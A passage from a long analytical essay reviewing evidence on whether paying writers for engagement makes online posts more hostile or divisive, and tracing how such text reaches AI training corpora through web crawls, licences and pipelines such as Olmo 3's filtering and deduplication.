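This is the best causal evidence that toxicity raises engagement, but it doesn't cover divisiveness, and most of it is about the platform's income. If a toxic comment keeps a reader on Facebook for another minute, the ads in that minute may appear beside someone else's post. The survey experiment comes closer to showing what an individual writer would gain, because the extra clicks went to the comments under the toxic posts.

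A less hostile feed does not always reduce engagement. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford discusses an experiment that tried alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. Average engagement across the three platforms did not change, but engagement on Twitter rose. The researchers said they did not know why, though Stafford speculates that Twitter had become so infuriating that its users found the alternatives a relief.

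### Why replies favour disagreement

People's reasons for replying to a post differ from their reasons for liking it. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared what X users care about with what the platform shows them. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 US users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and social security. They used a language model to label the values in posts from accounts these users followed, then measured which posts X's algorithm was more likely to promote to the For You feed.

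The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. The values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs (−0.150). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a repeat of the study, the correlation was again about −0.2 for Democrats but just above zero for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what users did over the next 24 hours.

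| Reaction | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Likes | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replies | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People reposted and liked what they agreed with, but their replies had almost no relation to their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, but in the ranking code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

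Suppose, as a simplified example, that a ranking system counts a reply 27 times as much as a like. A reader has a 10% chance of liking a friendly post and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127. The same reader has a 4% chance of liking a provocative post and a 0.5% chance of replying, so that post scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.175. The provocative post ranks higher, although the reader is less than half as likely to like or reply to it.

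The evidence that replies caused the mismatch is weak. Only 149 participants supplied the 961 reactions, and if 6.8% of those were replies, the finding depends on about 65 replies. The study is observational, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test. It also measured values rather than hostility. X most promoted the group of values comprising tradition, security and conformity to rules, and a post can praise all of these without attacking anyone. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the paper's finding by summarising it as users engaging more with content they disagree with, because this does not hold for likes or reposts.

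X has changed its ranking since then. Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, said in response to the study in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in feeds. He said that in July X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). If that estimate is right, provoking strangers into replying brought far less reach in late 2026 than when Epstein and colleagues collected their data.

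Politicians' exchanges with the other party can help test whether attention must push writers toward hostility. *From Attention to Dialogue* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied about 1.17 million Twitter posts by US state legislators from 2020 and 2021. About 82,000 of them addressed someone from the other party or shared that person's posts. The study compared each post's engagement with the same legislator's median over the previous two weeks, so famous legislators had no built-in advantage.

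The effect of hostility on engagement depended on the setting and the kind of hostility. When Republicans replied to Democrats, uncivil replies got more engagement than civil ones. When legislators mentioned an opponent in a post of their own, incivility reduced engagement by 8.3% for Democrats and 21% for Republicans. Angry words in these mentions, however, modestly raised engagement for both parties.

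Biswas and Lin then found that legislators whose cross-party mentions had done unusually well made slightly more of them the following week, about 2% more for Republicans and 1% for Democrats. They also used slightly more positive and opinionated language, and Republicans used more words of cause and explanation. There was no sign of more anger or toxicity.

This counts against the idea that writers always learn to be hostile from the attention they get, but the changes in style were only about 1%, and Biswas and Lin do not claim that engagement caused them. Word lists are also a crude way to find constructive language, since "because" can introduce an accusation as easily as an explanation. Only 1.1% of Republicans' cross-party posts and 2.3% of Democrats' were uncivil to begin with, so a small increase would have been hard to detect. The study also leaves out legislators' posts about the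 other party that weren't addressed to anyone in it, where much divisive rhetoric appears.

### What each payment rule buys

These differences between reactions matter because X has paid writers for several of them. When X paid writers for ads shown among the replies, they needed people to open the comments. The survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured almost exactly that action, and toxic posts produced more of it. Of the evidence that hostility earns writers more, this result most closely matches an actual payment rule.

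When X switched to paying for subscribers' likes, reposts and replies, the incentive became mixed. In Törnberg's data, warm posts and personal stories got more likes, while insults got more reposts. Which style paid better would have depended on how many likes and reposts a writer could get and how much X paid for each. Törnberg did not model replies on X, so there is no comparable estimate of which styles attract them.

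Payment for views should favour more analytical writing, if Törnberg's correlations hold for paid views. But Törnberg counted all views, not only the Home timeline views that X paid for. Replies can still lead to paid views through the ranking algorithm, so a change to the ranking can alter what earns money even if the payment rule stays the same.

Medium pays for reading time and Reddit pays for awards, but none of these researchers measured either one for individual posts. Even for X, they had no payout records. How much money hostility adds to a writer's earnings is therefore unknown, but the small correlations suggest that many writers would earn less from it than from posting more often.

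## How writing changes when pay depends on attention

Writers adapt to a payment rule only if they notice what it rewards and are willing to provide it. The best way to test whether they adapt is to pay randomly chosen writers for attention and leave the others on their old terms. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind at a Kenyan news site.

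### Pay-per-click at a Kenyan news site

The site earned money from advertising and published articles of up to 500 words by freelance writers across Kenya. The writers chose their own subjects, and since 2014 the site had paid them 100 Kenyan shillings (about $0.96) per published article. On September 2, 2017, it moved 74 randomly chosen writers to pay-per-click for five months and left 72 others on the fixed fee. Another 71 could choose either scheme, and 31% chose pay-per-click. The site did not tell the writers that this was an experiment. Kenya was in the middle of a disputed presidential election at the time. The Supreme Court had annulled the August vote, and the main challenger withdrew before the October rerun.

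Under the new terms, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing. Between 400 and 800 views, the rate was 125 shillings per 1,000 views, so an article with 800 views earned the old fee of 100 shillings. Each further 1,000 views added only 12 shillings, so an article needed about 9,100 views to earn twice the old fee. The site chose these rates to keep expected earnings the same, but the new terms were much riskier for writers. Under them, 27% of the articles in the site's earlier records would have earned nothing.

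All the writers could see how many views their articles got, starting six weeks before the switch, so differences between the groups are an effect of the money and not of seeing the numbers. The editors who approved the articles did not know how each writer was paid.

The table adds each estimated effect of pay-per-click to the average for writers on the fixed fee.

| | Fixed fee | Pay-per-click |
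|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | 5,245 |
| Minutes spent per article (self-reported) | 31 | 39 |
| Share of articles about politics | 35% | 68% |
| Share of articles about local news | 62% | 43% |
| Earnings per writer per day, in shillings | 62 | 32 |

The writers on pay-per-click published 74% fewer articles, but their articles drew about twice as many daily views in total. The share of articles about politics rose by 33 percentage points, and the share about local news fell by 19.

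The 33-point difference probably overstates how far pay-per-click moved writers toward politics, because the writers on the fixed fee also turned away from politics during the experiment. Balbuzanov and colleagues suggest that competition contributed to this. Editors often rejected articles that were too similar to existing ones, so pay-per-click writers rushing to cover politics may have pushed fixed-fee writers onto other subjects. If a whole site switched to pay-per-click, there would be no fixed-fee writers to push away, and the overall shift could be smaller.

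Pay-per-click raised the share of articles that were political, but it roughly halved the number of political articles and eliminated most of the others. The figures in the table imply that over 100 days, a writer on pay-per-click published about 11 political articles and 5 others, compared with 22 political articles and 40 others from a writer on the fixed fee. A corpus of everything the two groups published would therefore get most of its political text from the fixed-fee writers.

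The tone changed too. Headlines contained 17% fewer positive words, though no more negative ones. For the body text, Balbuzanov and colleagues subtracted negative words from positive ones, adjusted for length, and found that articles became 58% more negative. The change of subject may explain some of this, since a report on an annulled election needs more negative words than a report on a new village school.

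The evidence on toxicity is much weaker. The average score was 83% higher under pay-per-click, but that was a rise from only 0.004 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result held when Balbuzanov and colleagues left out the most prolific writers, but not when they used a stricter estimate of the uncertainty or a different statistical model. Toxicity also rose by about as much among the writers who could choose their terms, although fewer than a third of them had chosen pay-per-click. If pay-per-click were the cause, toxicity should have risen much less in that group.

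Editors rated each article from 1 to 5 for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, with instructions to ignore its likely popularity. Pay-per-click had no clear effect on these ratings. The writers seem to have used the extra eight minutes per article to attract readers, but editors did not find the articles noticeably less impartial.

None of these measures captures divisive rhetoric. Balbuzanov and colleagues planned to have people rate the articles for negativity toward ethnic groups and political parties, but the online marketplace they meant to use had only nine Kenyan raters. The experiment is strong evidence that payment can change what people write about and reasonable evidence that it can change their tone, but it doesn't show whether payment leads writers to attack opposing groups more often.

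It is also unclear how deliberate the changes were. Writers predicted each article's views when they submitted it, and those paid per click did not get better at predicting. Political and national stories got more views, as did articles with less positive wording, but the writers' predictions only weakly reflected these patterns. They may have moved toward popular subjects by trial and error, or because people in Kenya were talking about the election.

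### Bloggers on Sina who had earned nothing before

The Kenyan writers already earned money from writing. Most people who post online do not, and are more like the bloggers studied in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* (Sun and Zhu, 2013). In September 2007, the Chinese web portal Sina announced that it would put advertisements on blogs and give the bloggers half the revenue. It tested the scheme with invited bloggers, then opened it in April 2008 to others whose blogs had at least 700 page views a week for four weeks.

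Sun and Zhu compared 4,200 bloggers who joined the payment scheme after April 2008 with 26,974 who did not, using 4.4 million posts. They called a post popular if it carried one of the 150 tags with the most page views that month. These posts made up 23% of the total and drew 63% of the page views. The average share of popular posts rose from 28% before the announcement to 41% after the scheme opened among bloggers who joined, and stayed at about 12% among the others.

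The study's largest estimate of the scheme's effect is 13 percentage points, and its simpler models give 7 to 10. About half of the increase came from the stock market, celebrities and sexually suggestive material. The shift did not fade during the 16 months after the announcement.

The posts also became more elaborate. Participants' posts grew from an average of about 1,000 Chinese characters to almost 1,200, while other bloggers' posts got shorter. The average number of pictures per post rose from 0.4 to 2.4, and a larger share of readers bookmarked the posts. Sun and Zhu treat these as signs of quality, though none of them measures accuracy or fairness. Participants also posted more often, especially once the scheme had opened to everyone, but Sun and Zhu show this only by comparing averages, without the adjustments they made for the other results.

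The main weakness of Sun and Zhu's study is that bloggers chose whether to join the payment scheme, so those who already planned to write more about celebrities might have been more likely to apply. The two groups did not follow clearly different trends in the four months before the announcement, which makes this less likely. Sun and Zhu also used each blog's age and past posting rate to predict who would join, assuming that neither directly affects what bloggers write about. That assumption is questionable, because people who have blogged for longer may have learned what readers like.

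Bloggers who never joined the scheme may have responded to it too. Those who started blogging after the announcement were more likely to write about popular subjects, perhaps because they hoped to qualify later. If so, the comparison would understate the scheme's effect.

Bloggers earned little at first, about 4.5 yuan ($0.69) per 1,000 ad impressions, and Sina paid out only when the balance passed 100 yuan. With one ad impression per page view, a blog with 700 views a week would have needed about 32 weeks to reach its first payment. Yet the participants who were below the traffic requirement before the announcement changed the most. In one of the models, their share of popular posts rose by 14.8 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for those who already met the requirement. The very popular bloggers had less room to change because they were already writing about popular subjects.

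Sina generally did not allow politically controversial posts, so the study could not have detected a move toward partisan attacks. Together with the Kenyan results, its findings suggest that payment moves writers toward whatever already has a large audience. In Kenya in late 2017 that was national politics, and on Sina it was share prices and film stars. If so, a payment scheme would make writing more divisive only where divisive writing already draws the attention that the scheme rewards.

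### Why output fell in Kenya and rose on Sina

Pay-per-click replaced the guaranteed fee that the Kenyan site had paid for every published article. Sina, by contrast, had paid nothing before, so any payment was an additional reason to post.

Balbuzanov and colleagues explain the fall in output with a model in which writers choose both how many articles to write and how much effort to put into each. Under pay-per-click, the number of articles is proportional to what one more article is worth to the writer:

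value of one more article = expected payment + gain from extra effort − cost of the risk

Suppose the expected payment is 100 shillings, the same as the old fee, and a writer can gain another 20 by working harder on the article. A writer who strongly dislikes uncertain income might count the risk as a cost of 60 shillings. Another article is then worth 60 shillings to this writer instead of 100, and they produce 40% fewer articles. A writer who doesn't mind risk values it at 120 shillings and produces 20% more.

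The results fit this explanation. Before the experiment, about 59% of the writers had answered a survey question about how willing they were to take risks. Under pay-per-click, the cautious ones published much less, while those who liked risk published about as much as before. But some writers may have given up because they could not attract enough readers.

Most social media platforms are closer to Sina in this respect, because their users wrote without pay before the schemes began. Paying them should therefore lead to more posts. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) reports such an increase on the Chinese platform Weibo after it began paying users to correct other users' posts. This increase may affect a corpus as much as any change in style. If paid writers double their output and others do not, the paid writers' share of the text grows even if nobody writes differently.

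### How video creators responded to changes in eligibility

If money makes people produce more, taking it away should make them produce less. A YouTube rule change in February 2018 made it possible to test this. Advertisers had boycotted the platform after their ads appeared next to hateful videos, an episode known as the "Adpocalypse", and YouTube responded by limiting advertising revenue to channels with at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Channels below either threshold lost their partner status, even if their own videos had caused no problem.

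Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023), in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, compared German channels just below 1,000 subscribers with those just above. Channels this close to the threshold should be alike in most ways, so a sudden difference between the two groups is probably an effect of the rule. The main sample had 484 channels with 900 to 1,200 subscribers, and the two groups had not differed clearly in the six months before the change.

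Over the next six months, creators who lost access uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month than those who kept it, a large effect given that the average for the whole sample was 3.2. Their videos' share of likes among all likes and dislikes was 4.8 percentage points lower, although the evidence is weaker. They also used about 25 fewer different video keywords a month. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues interpret this as a loss of diversity, but someone who uploads fewer videos will usually need fewer keywords anyway.

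Creators who lost access to payment kept producing the same share of mainstream content. So those who move toward popular subjects when pay starts may not move back when it stops. For video, the evidence is mixed on whether pay moves creators toward popular subjects at all. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues cite work by Kerkhof in which YouTube creators who put more advertising in their videos became less likely to copy mainstream content, apparently because competition in mainstream content was so strong.

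Money may also not be the main reason for the drop in uploads. According to YouTube, 99% of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year, and 90% had earned less than $2.50 in the last month. Creators also lost their YouTube partner status and, for a time, the prospect of earning more later. The drop was concentrated among creators who had been on YouTube longer, which suggests that they felt rejected by a platform they had worked on for years. The main results exclude the roughly 46% of channels in the original data that had left YouTube by late 2020.

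In May 2023, TikTok began its Creativity Program in the United States and other countries. The program paid only for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compares a random sample of 10,000 videos from before the program began with a sample of the same size from after. The share of videos longer than a minute rose from 0.39% to 1.03%, while the share about conspiracy theories remained stable. Creators seem to have responded to the length requirement without turning to conspiracy theories, a type of sensational content that the program did not require. However, there was no comparison group, so something else may have caused the increase in long videos.

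### What money adds to attention

People also write more when they get attention but no money, so it is unclear how much of the change in paid writing would have happened without the pay.

Twitter ran an experiment on attention in September 2021, before it paid creators a share of its revenue. For two weeks, it multiplied the ranking scores of tweets from about 1.6 million randomly chosen users by 16, and left the scores of about 3.2 million others alone. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed what the users did next. The promoted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the others. The median was 8 in both groups, so a minority of users got most of the additional attention.

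In the following two weeks, the promoted users wrote an average of 0.66 more tweets than the others, who wrote about 38, an increase of less than 2%. Mummalaneni and colleagues estimate that one more reaction led the most responsive 1% of users to spend another 2.4 minutes on Twitter, and everyone else about seven seconds. The most responsive users tended to have older accounts and more followers but to visit less regularly. Attention brought some of them back to the platform, but this doesn't show that it changed how active users write.

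Attention had larger effects on Reddit, where most users are anonymous and, at the time, could not earn money from their posts. In *Paying Attention*, Srinivasan (2023) used about a thousand automated accounts to add comments written by a language model to users' posts. People who received three extra comments supplied 15% more posts over the next week, on a measure that also accounted for post quality.

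Six extra comments had no average effect on how much people posted. Other Reddit users disliked these comments more and were more likely to accuse the accounts of being bots. When Srinivasan separated the comments by how other users had received them, well-received comments increased posting and poorly received ones reduced it. At least on Reddit, with no money involved, poor-quality attention discouraged people, which counts against the idea that any reaction, even an angry reply, encourages a writer.

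Srinivasan also examined what happened after a post went viral, which he defined as getting more upvotes than 80% of posts. Over the next month, people whose posts went viral produced 183% more posts a day than people whose posts did not. The first 20 upvotes made much more difference than the next 200. This part of the study was not randomised, so a writer's growing skill could explain some of the increase. But output jumped suddenly and then faded, whereas growing skill should have produced a steady rise.

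If extra attention loses its value so quickly, cash should matter most to writers who already have an audience. This fits Chen and colleagues' model, in which a platform rewards creators with attention first and pays the most successful in cash. But established writers may have little left to change. On Sina, bloggers who already had enough traffic to qualify shifted their subjects less than those who did not.

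The Twitter and Reddit experiments measured how much people posted, not whether they became more hostile or political, so researchers can't use them to calculate how much divisiveness payment adds beyond the effect of attention. The Kenyan experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of money, because all the writers could see their view counts. But its comparison group still received a fee for each article, so it tested a change in the basis of payment rather than the introduction of payment. To separate the effects of payment and attention, a platform would have to show all its writers the same information about their audience, pay a random half of them per view, and compare how the two halves wrote about their opponents.

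### Mass-produced posts and political accounts run from abroad

The writers in Kenya and on Sina worked before generative AI could produce a post in seconds. In the hourly example from the section on payment rules, the fast writer earned more because each post took only ten minutes. AI shortens that time so much that a writer can profit from posts that earn only a few cents.

Maldita, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, found this kind of mass production on TikTok, where it identified 550 accounts that had posted about 5,800 AI-made videos of protests. Videos like these take little effort to make and use a real conflict to attract viewers. The people who make them don't need to support either side.

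The dozens of pro-Trump accounts on X that turned out to be based abroad may also have been run for money. X's head of product planned to give more weight to views from a creator's home region, which shows that he saw a financial motive for seeking foreign audiences. Payments that would be trivial in the United States can be a meaningful income in a country with low wages, and American politics offers a large audience that reacts strongly.

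But an account's location does not show why its owner posts. The owner could be paid by X, work for a government, sell merchandise or sincerely care about American politics. Roboin Blog (2026) reported that when X proposed its regional rule, one creator who said they lived in France objected that 43% of their audience was in the United States and that they wrote in English to reach more people. A researcher who treated every foreign account with an American audience as profiteering would wrongly include this one.

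Neither case shows how common the behaviour is. Investigators found these accounts because they were looking for suspicious ones, and the 550 accounts could be most of those posting about protests or a tiny fraction. Estimating the share would require a random sample of political posts and a reliable way to recognise the mass-produced ones. High view counts would not show how common the behaviour is either, since a few successful videos can account for most of the views.

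Without payment records, these cases cannot show that payment schemes caused the posts. TikTok's main scheme paid for original videos longer than a minute, so many short clips would have earned nothing directly, although they could help an account gain followers before it turned to paid content or sponsors. To attribute the videos to a payment scheme, investigators would need to know which accounts were paid and whether they posted less when the payments stopped. For the accounts on X, they would also need to know whether the owners wrote the same things before they could earn money.

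Controversy does not always increase income, even for people who are clearly trying to earn money. Bertaglia, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2024), in *The Monetisation of Toxicity*, studied 20 YouTube channels known for controversies, with more than 16,000 videos and 105 million comments. Videos with more toxic comments got more engagement but showed fewer signs of commercial activity, such as sponsorships, affiliate links and merchandise. Sponsors may avoid a creator whose audience is fighting, or creators may hold back advertising during a scandal.

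This is only a correlation, and it concerns toxicity in the audience's comments, not in the creators' own language. Bertaglia and colleagues looked for links and keywords in the video descriptions and had no data on what YouTube paid. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that every angry reaction earns money. A quarrel can earn a creator more under a scheme that pays per view but also drive sponsors away, so the creator's total income could rise or fall.

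### Why X's revenue sharing is hard to study

X is the most relevant platform for the claim because it paid for text, carried a lot of political argument and rewarded replies for more than two years. There appears to be no causal study of how its payments changed what people wrote. The public debate relies mostly on examples of hostile accounts that received money, but those accounts may have been just as hostile before they were paid.

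The closest work is *The Transparency Dilemma* (Coles, 2025), a Princeton University undergraduate thesis about users who interacted with four accounts that X had banned and later reinstated, including those of Donald Trump and the Republican politician Marjorie Taylor Greene. Coles measured the sentiment and toxicity of these users' posts before and after each reinstatement. Some changes were statistically significant, but Coles judged them too small to matter in practice. The thesis discusses payments as one of several changes at X, but it does not compare creators with and without pay, so it does not test whether revenue sharing made writers more divisive.

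A before-and-after comparison needs a clear starting date, which the scheme lacks. Musk announced it in February 2023, and the first payments, in July, covered the months since then, as the advocacy group Media Matters noted. Some writers may have changed their posts in February, hoping to be paid, and others in July, after seeing what people had earned. Using July as the starting point would count the new style of those who changed early as their normal one, making the effect look smaller.

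Musk had made many other changes since buying the company in October 2022. According to Coles, these included restoring banned accounts, introducing a new system of paid verification and ending earlier transparency measures. Media Matters reported that some of the right-wing figures who received early payments had been banned before Musk took over. If their followers saw more hostile posts in 2023 than in 2022, the simplest explanation is that these people could post again, whether or not X paid them.

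The scheme's later history is also hard to interpret. In June 2024, X made likes private, so people could approve of a post without others knowing. A study of the period might have to account for this change as well.

*Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) reports no detectable change in likes for accounts that people might be embarrassed to support. X also changed what it paid for in November 2024 and January 2026. Even under the original rule, the same post could earn different amounts from month to month because payments depended on advertisers. By late 2024, a record number of advertisers planned to spend less on X, according to Tubefilter's *Advertisers don’t want to give X money* (2024).

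Researchers also lack records of who received payments and how much. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), which describes a field experiment on X, notes that the free, Basic and Pro versions of X's data service no longer provide data on who follows an account. Without that data, it is harder to tell whether a writer's posts drew more reactions because the writing changed or because the audience changed.

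Copying the YouTube study by comparing creators just above and just below X's requirement of 5 million impressions in three months could miss the payment scheme's effect. On Sina, bloggers who had not yet qualified changed their writing the most, because they were trying to get in. If creators on X did the same, those just below the requirement would be chasing attention as hard as those just above it, and the comparison could show no difference even if the scheme had changed both groups.

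## How this writing enters AI training data

Even if X's payments changed what people wrote, this could affect a language model only if a developer trained it on that writing. Developers get human writing mainly by copying it from the open web, buying licences to it, or using posts from platforms they own.

### Crawls, licences and platforms' own posts

Most text from ad-funded websites reaches developers through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that dates back to 2008. This is the most likely route for text shaped by payment schemes, because some websites paid writers by traffic long before X paid anyone to post. Balbuzanov and colleagues trace such contracts for journalists to the gossip site Gawker and note that Forbes later adopted them. But crawlers don't record how a site pays its writers, so nobody can count the articles in a corpus that were paid for this way.

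Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6% blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Among 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating site had assessed, 34.2% blocked GPTBot, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of outlet.

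| News outlets | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

A crawler that follows these requests will miss more text from careful outlets than from partisan ones. It will also miss Medium, which pays writers largely by reading time and announced in 2023 that it would block AI crawlers.

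Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked at FineWeb, a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl. The share of text from hyperpartisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. These percentages are presumably shares of the text from sites with a partisanship score, not of all FineWeb text. The researchers do not claim that blocking caused the rise. Its size is also uncertain, because they report much larger increases when comparing the periods before and after 2023 (54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right).

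A site counts as "hyperpartisan" here if the Twitter users who shared its links were mostly registered with one party. The word pairs most typical of the left-wing sites included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", and those typical of the right-wing sites included "Jesus" with "God". A university's news page or a church's sermons can be hyperpartisan in this sense without attacking anyone, so the rise is weak evidence that the corpus became more divisive.

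Blocking also does little about pages that crawlers have already copied. In FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb selected for educational value, more than 20% of the text from crawls before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl. The remaining web text has not become less educational overall. The share of FineWeb that meets FineWeb-Edu's standard grew from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

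Some publishers block most AI crawlers but admit those of a company that has bought a licence. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers for this reason. Reddit announced deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Its text may include comments by people hoping to earn money from "gold" awards, but neither company has published how much Reddit text it trains on or whether it uses votes to select comments. Technical reports can also be vague about other suppliers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes 245 billion raw web pages to "third-party providers" and a subset of Common Crawl.

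X and Meta both pay people for posts and train models on them. Meta has said it trains on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. X's terms give it a licence to use posts for "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models, whether generative or another type", according to a copy from October 1, 2026 in ConductAtlas' *License Includes AI and Machine Learning Training* (2026). New terms took effect eight days later, but X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change to this licence. According to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, which summarises the new version, X owes users nothing for the licence beyond access to the platform. A creator may therefore earn money from the attention a post gets, but not from its use in training.

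In July 2024, X users discovered a setting, on by default, that let the company train its chatbot Grok on their posts and their conversations with Grok (MacRumors, *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users*, 2024). Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, anyone who signs in to Grok with an X account also allows Grok's developer to import their post history.

X's licence allows it to train Grok on posts, but X has not disclosed what share of Grok's training text comes from its platform, or whether it gives popular posts more weight. X knows how much engagement each post got and which accounts it paid, so it could use either to select posts. Text shaped by creator payments could make up a larger share of Grok's training data than of any web crawl, but outsiders cannot check this.

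### How web pages became part of Olmo 3

Developers of open models publish more about their training data. Ettinger and colleagues describe how they turned 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl into the web portion of Dolma 3 Mix, Olmo 3's pretraining data. The crawls ran from 2013 to the end of 2024. X first paid creators in July 2023, so only about the last year and a half of the crawls could contain posts written for its payments.

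**Extraction and basic filters.** A program first strips out each page's code and keeps the text. Filters then remove spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages with many symbols or much repetition. The length filters alone remove 40% of the documents. No step after extraction uses a count of views or likes, so popularity can affect a page's weight only indirectly.

Other rules delete phrases such as "read more..." and drop any page with fewer than five sentences. They also drop pages where at least a fifth of the sentences look suspicious, for instance because many words are capitalised. About 15% of the documents remain.

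These filters reduce the share of short viral posts in the training data. A page that contains a single tweet would fail the five-sentence rule, and some clickbait would fail the rule on capitals. But the filters apply to whole pages, so a long thread of short, angry replies could pass.

**Deduplication.** Popular text tends to exist in many copies. Olmo 3's developers first removed exact copies of whole documents, which cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They then removed near-copies, leaving 9.8 billion, and deleted long passages that recurred across documents. An article that 1,000 sites have copied word for word appears in the corpus once, so it loses most of the advantage it gained from being copied.

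Short posts can escape deduplication. The last step looks for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, and a standard 280-character post in English takes up only about 280 bytes. If 50 otherwise different news articles quote the same inflammatory tweet, the tweet can remain in the corpus 50 times.

Some developers use the information in duplicates. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, treats duplication as an indirect sign of quality. Its developers counted a document three times if it had two to five duplicates and ten times if it had more than 1,000. This rule gives widely copied text more weight, but documents with more than 100 duplicates still made up only about 0.3% of the training mix. Duplicates are also a poor measure of engagement, since sites copy legal notices and press releases that few people read.

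**Quality scores.** Olmo 3's developers next sorted pages into 24 topics, using categories from *Organize the Web* (2025). A classifier scored each page by how closely it resembled conversations with AI assistants and answers from a Reddit forum, which served as good examples. The developers ranked pages within each topic, discarded the bottom 40% and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

A political page is therefore compared only with other political pages. An incoherent rant is probably dropped, and a fluent article may be counted seven times. But the examples aren't labeled for divisiveness, so a well-written attack on the other party could score as highly as a balanced explanation. This step may favor or disfavor high-engagement writing, depending on whether it reads like the examples.

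**Mixing.** To decide how much of each topic to include, the developers trained many small models on different mixtures and tested them on mathematics, coding and question answering. The best mixture contained far more science, mathematics, technology and software than the web does. The combined share of the other topics therefore fell, which probably reduced the share of political argument, although the developers did not set out to do this. The share of ordinary web pages also fell relative to other sources.

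| Source | Share of available text | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Papers from arXiv | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The developers used Reddit again in midtraining, the shorter stage that follows. They chose academic forums and had a language model rewrite posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. The questions came to 21.6 billion tokens, and the developers used 5.9 billion of them, which made up 5.9% of the tokens in that stage. Such rewriting can preserve facts and errors from Reddit, but it removes most of the writers' style. A list that only names Reddit as a source would not show whether the text had been rewritten.

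### Are tweets common in training data?

Published lists of components do not support the claim by Xing and colleagues that Twitter data is "widely present in LLM pre-training corpora", which they give as one reason for experimenting on Twitter posts. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, has 22 components, including Stack Exchange, Hacker News and YouTube subtitles, but not Twitter. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven components for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor: general web pages, academic papers, arXiv, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, encyclopedic text, and other code. None of these is a collection of tweets, and neither is any of Olmo 3's six pretraining sources.

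The models may still have trained on tweets, because news articles quote them, other websites collect them, and people paste them into forums. The "web pages" components could contain millions of tweets that no list mentions. But a tweet in a news article is surrounded by the journalist's text, so a model learns something different from it than from a long run of posts.

Some developers have used far more social media. Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model listed multilingual "social media conversations" as half of the training data, without naming the platforms. Grok is probably another exception, given X's terms. The claim by Xing and colleagues is therefore plausible if it means that most large corpora contain some tweets. The open corpora are evidence against the stronger reading, that tweets make up a substantial share, but most closed developers have not released the figures needed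 to check it.

Articles on ad-funded websites therefore matter more than posts on X, at least for models like Olmo 3. The Kenyan experiment, in which a news site paid some writers per click, may cover text more like these models' training data than any study of tweets does.

### Where votes choose the text

The Olmo 3 pipeline does not use engagement counts for the pages it processes. But developers have used votes to find pages, train quality classifiers and teach models which answers people prefer.

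To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. It treated the score as a sign of quality, as EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2* explains. OpenAI never released this dataset, called WebText, so other researchers rebuilt it. Their first copy contained about 8 million documents, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. EleutherAI's larger version, OpenWebText2, uses the same minimum score and is part of The Pile.

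A score of 3 is easy to reach because a Reddit post starts with one point and needs only two more upvotes than downvotes. The rule removes links that nobody liked, but it doesn't single out those that went viral. People also vote on the Reddit post rather than the linked page, and they can upvote a headline without opening the link.

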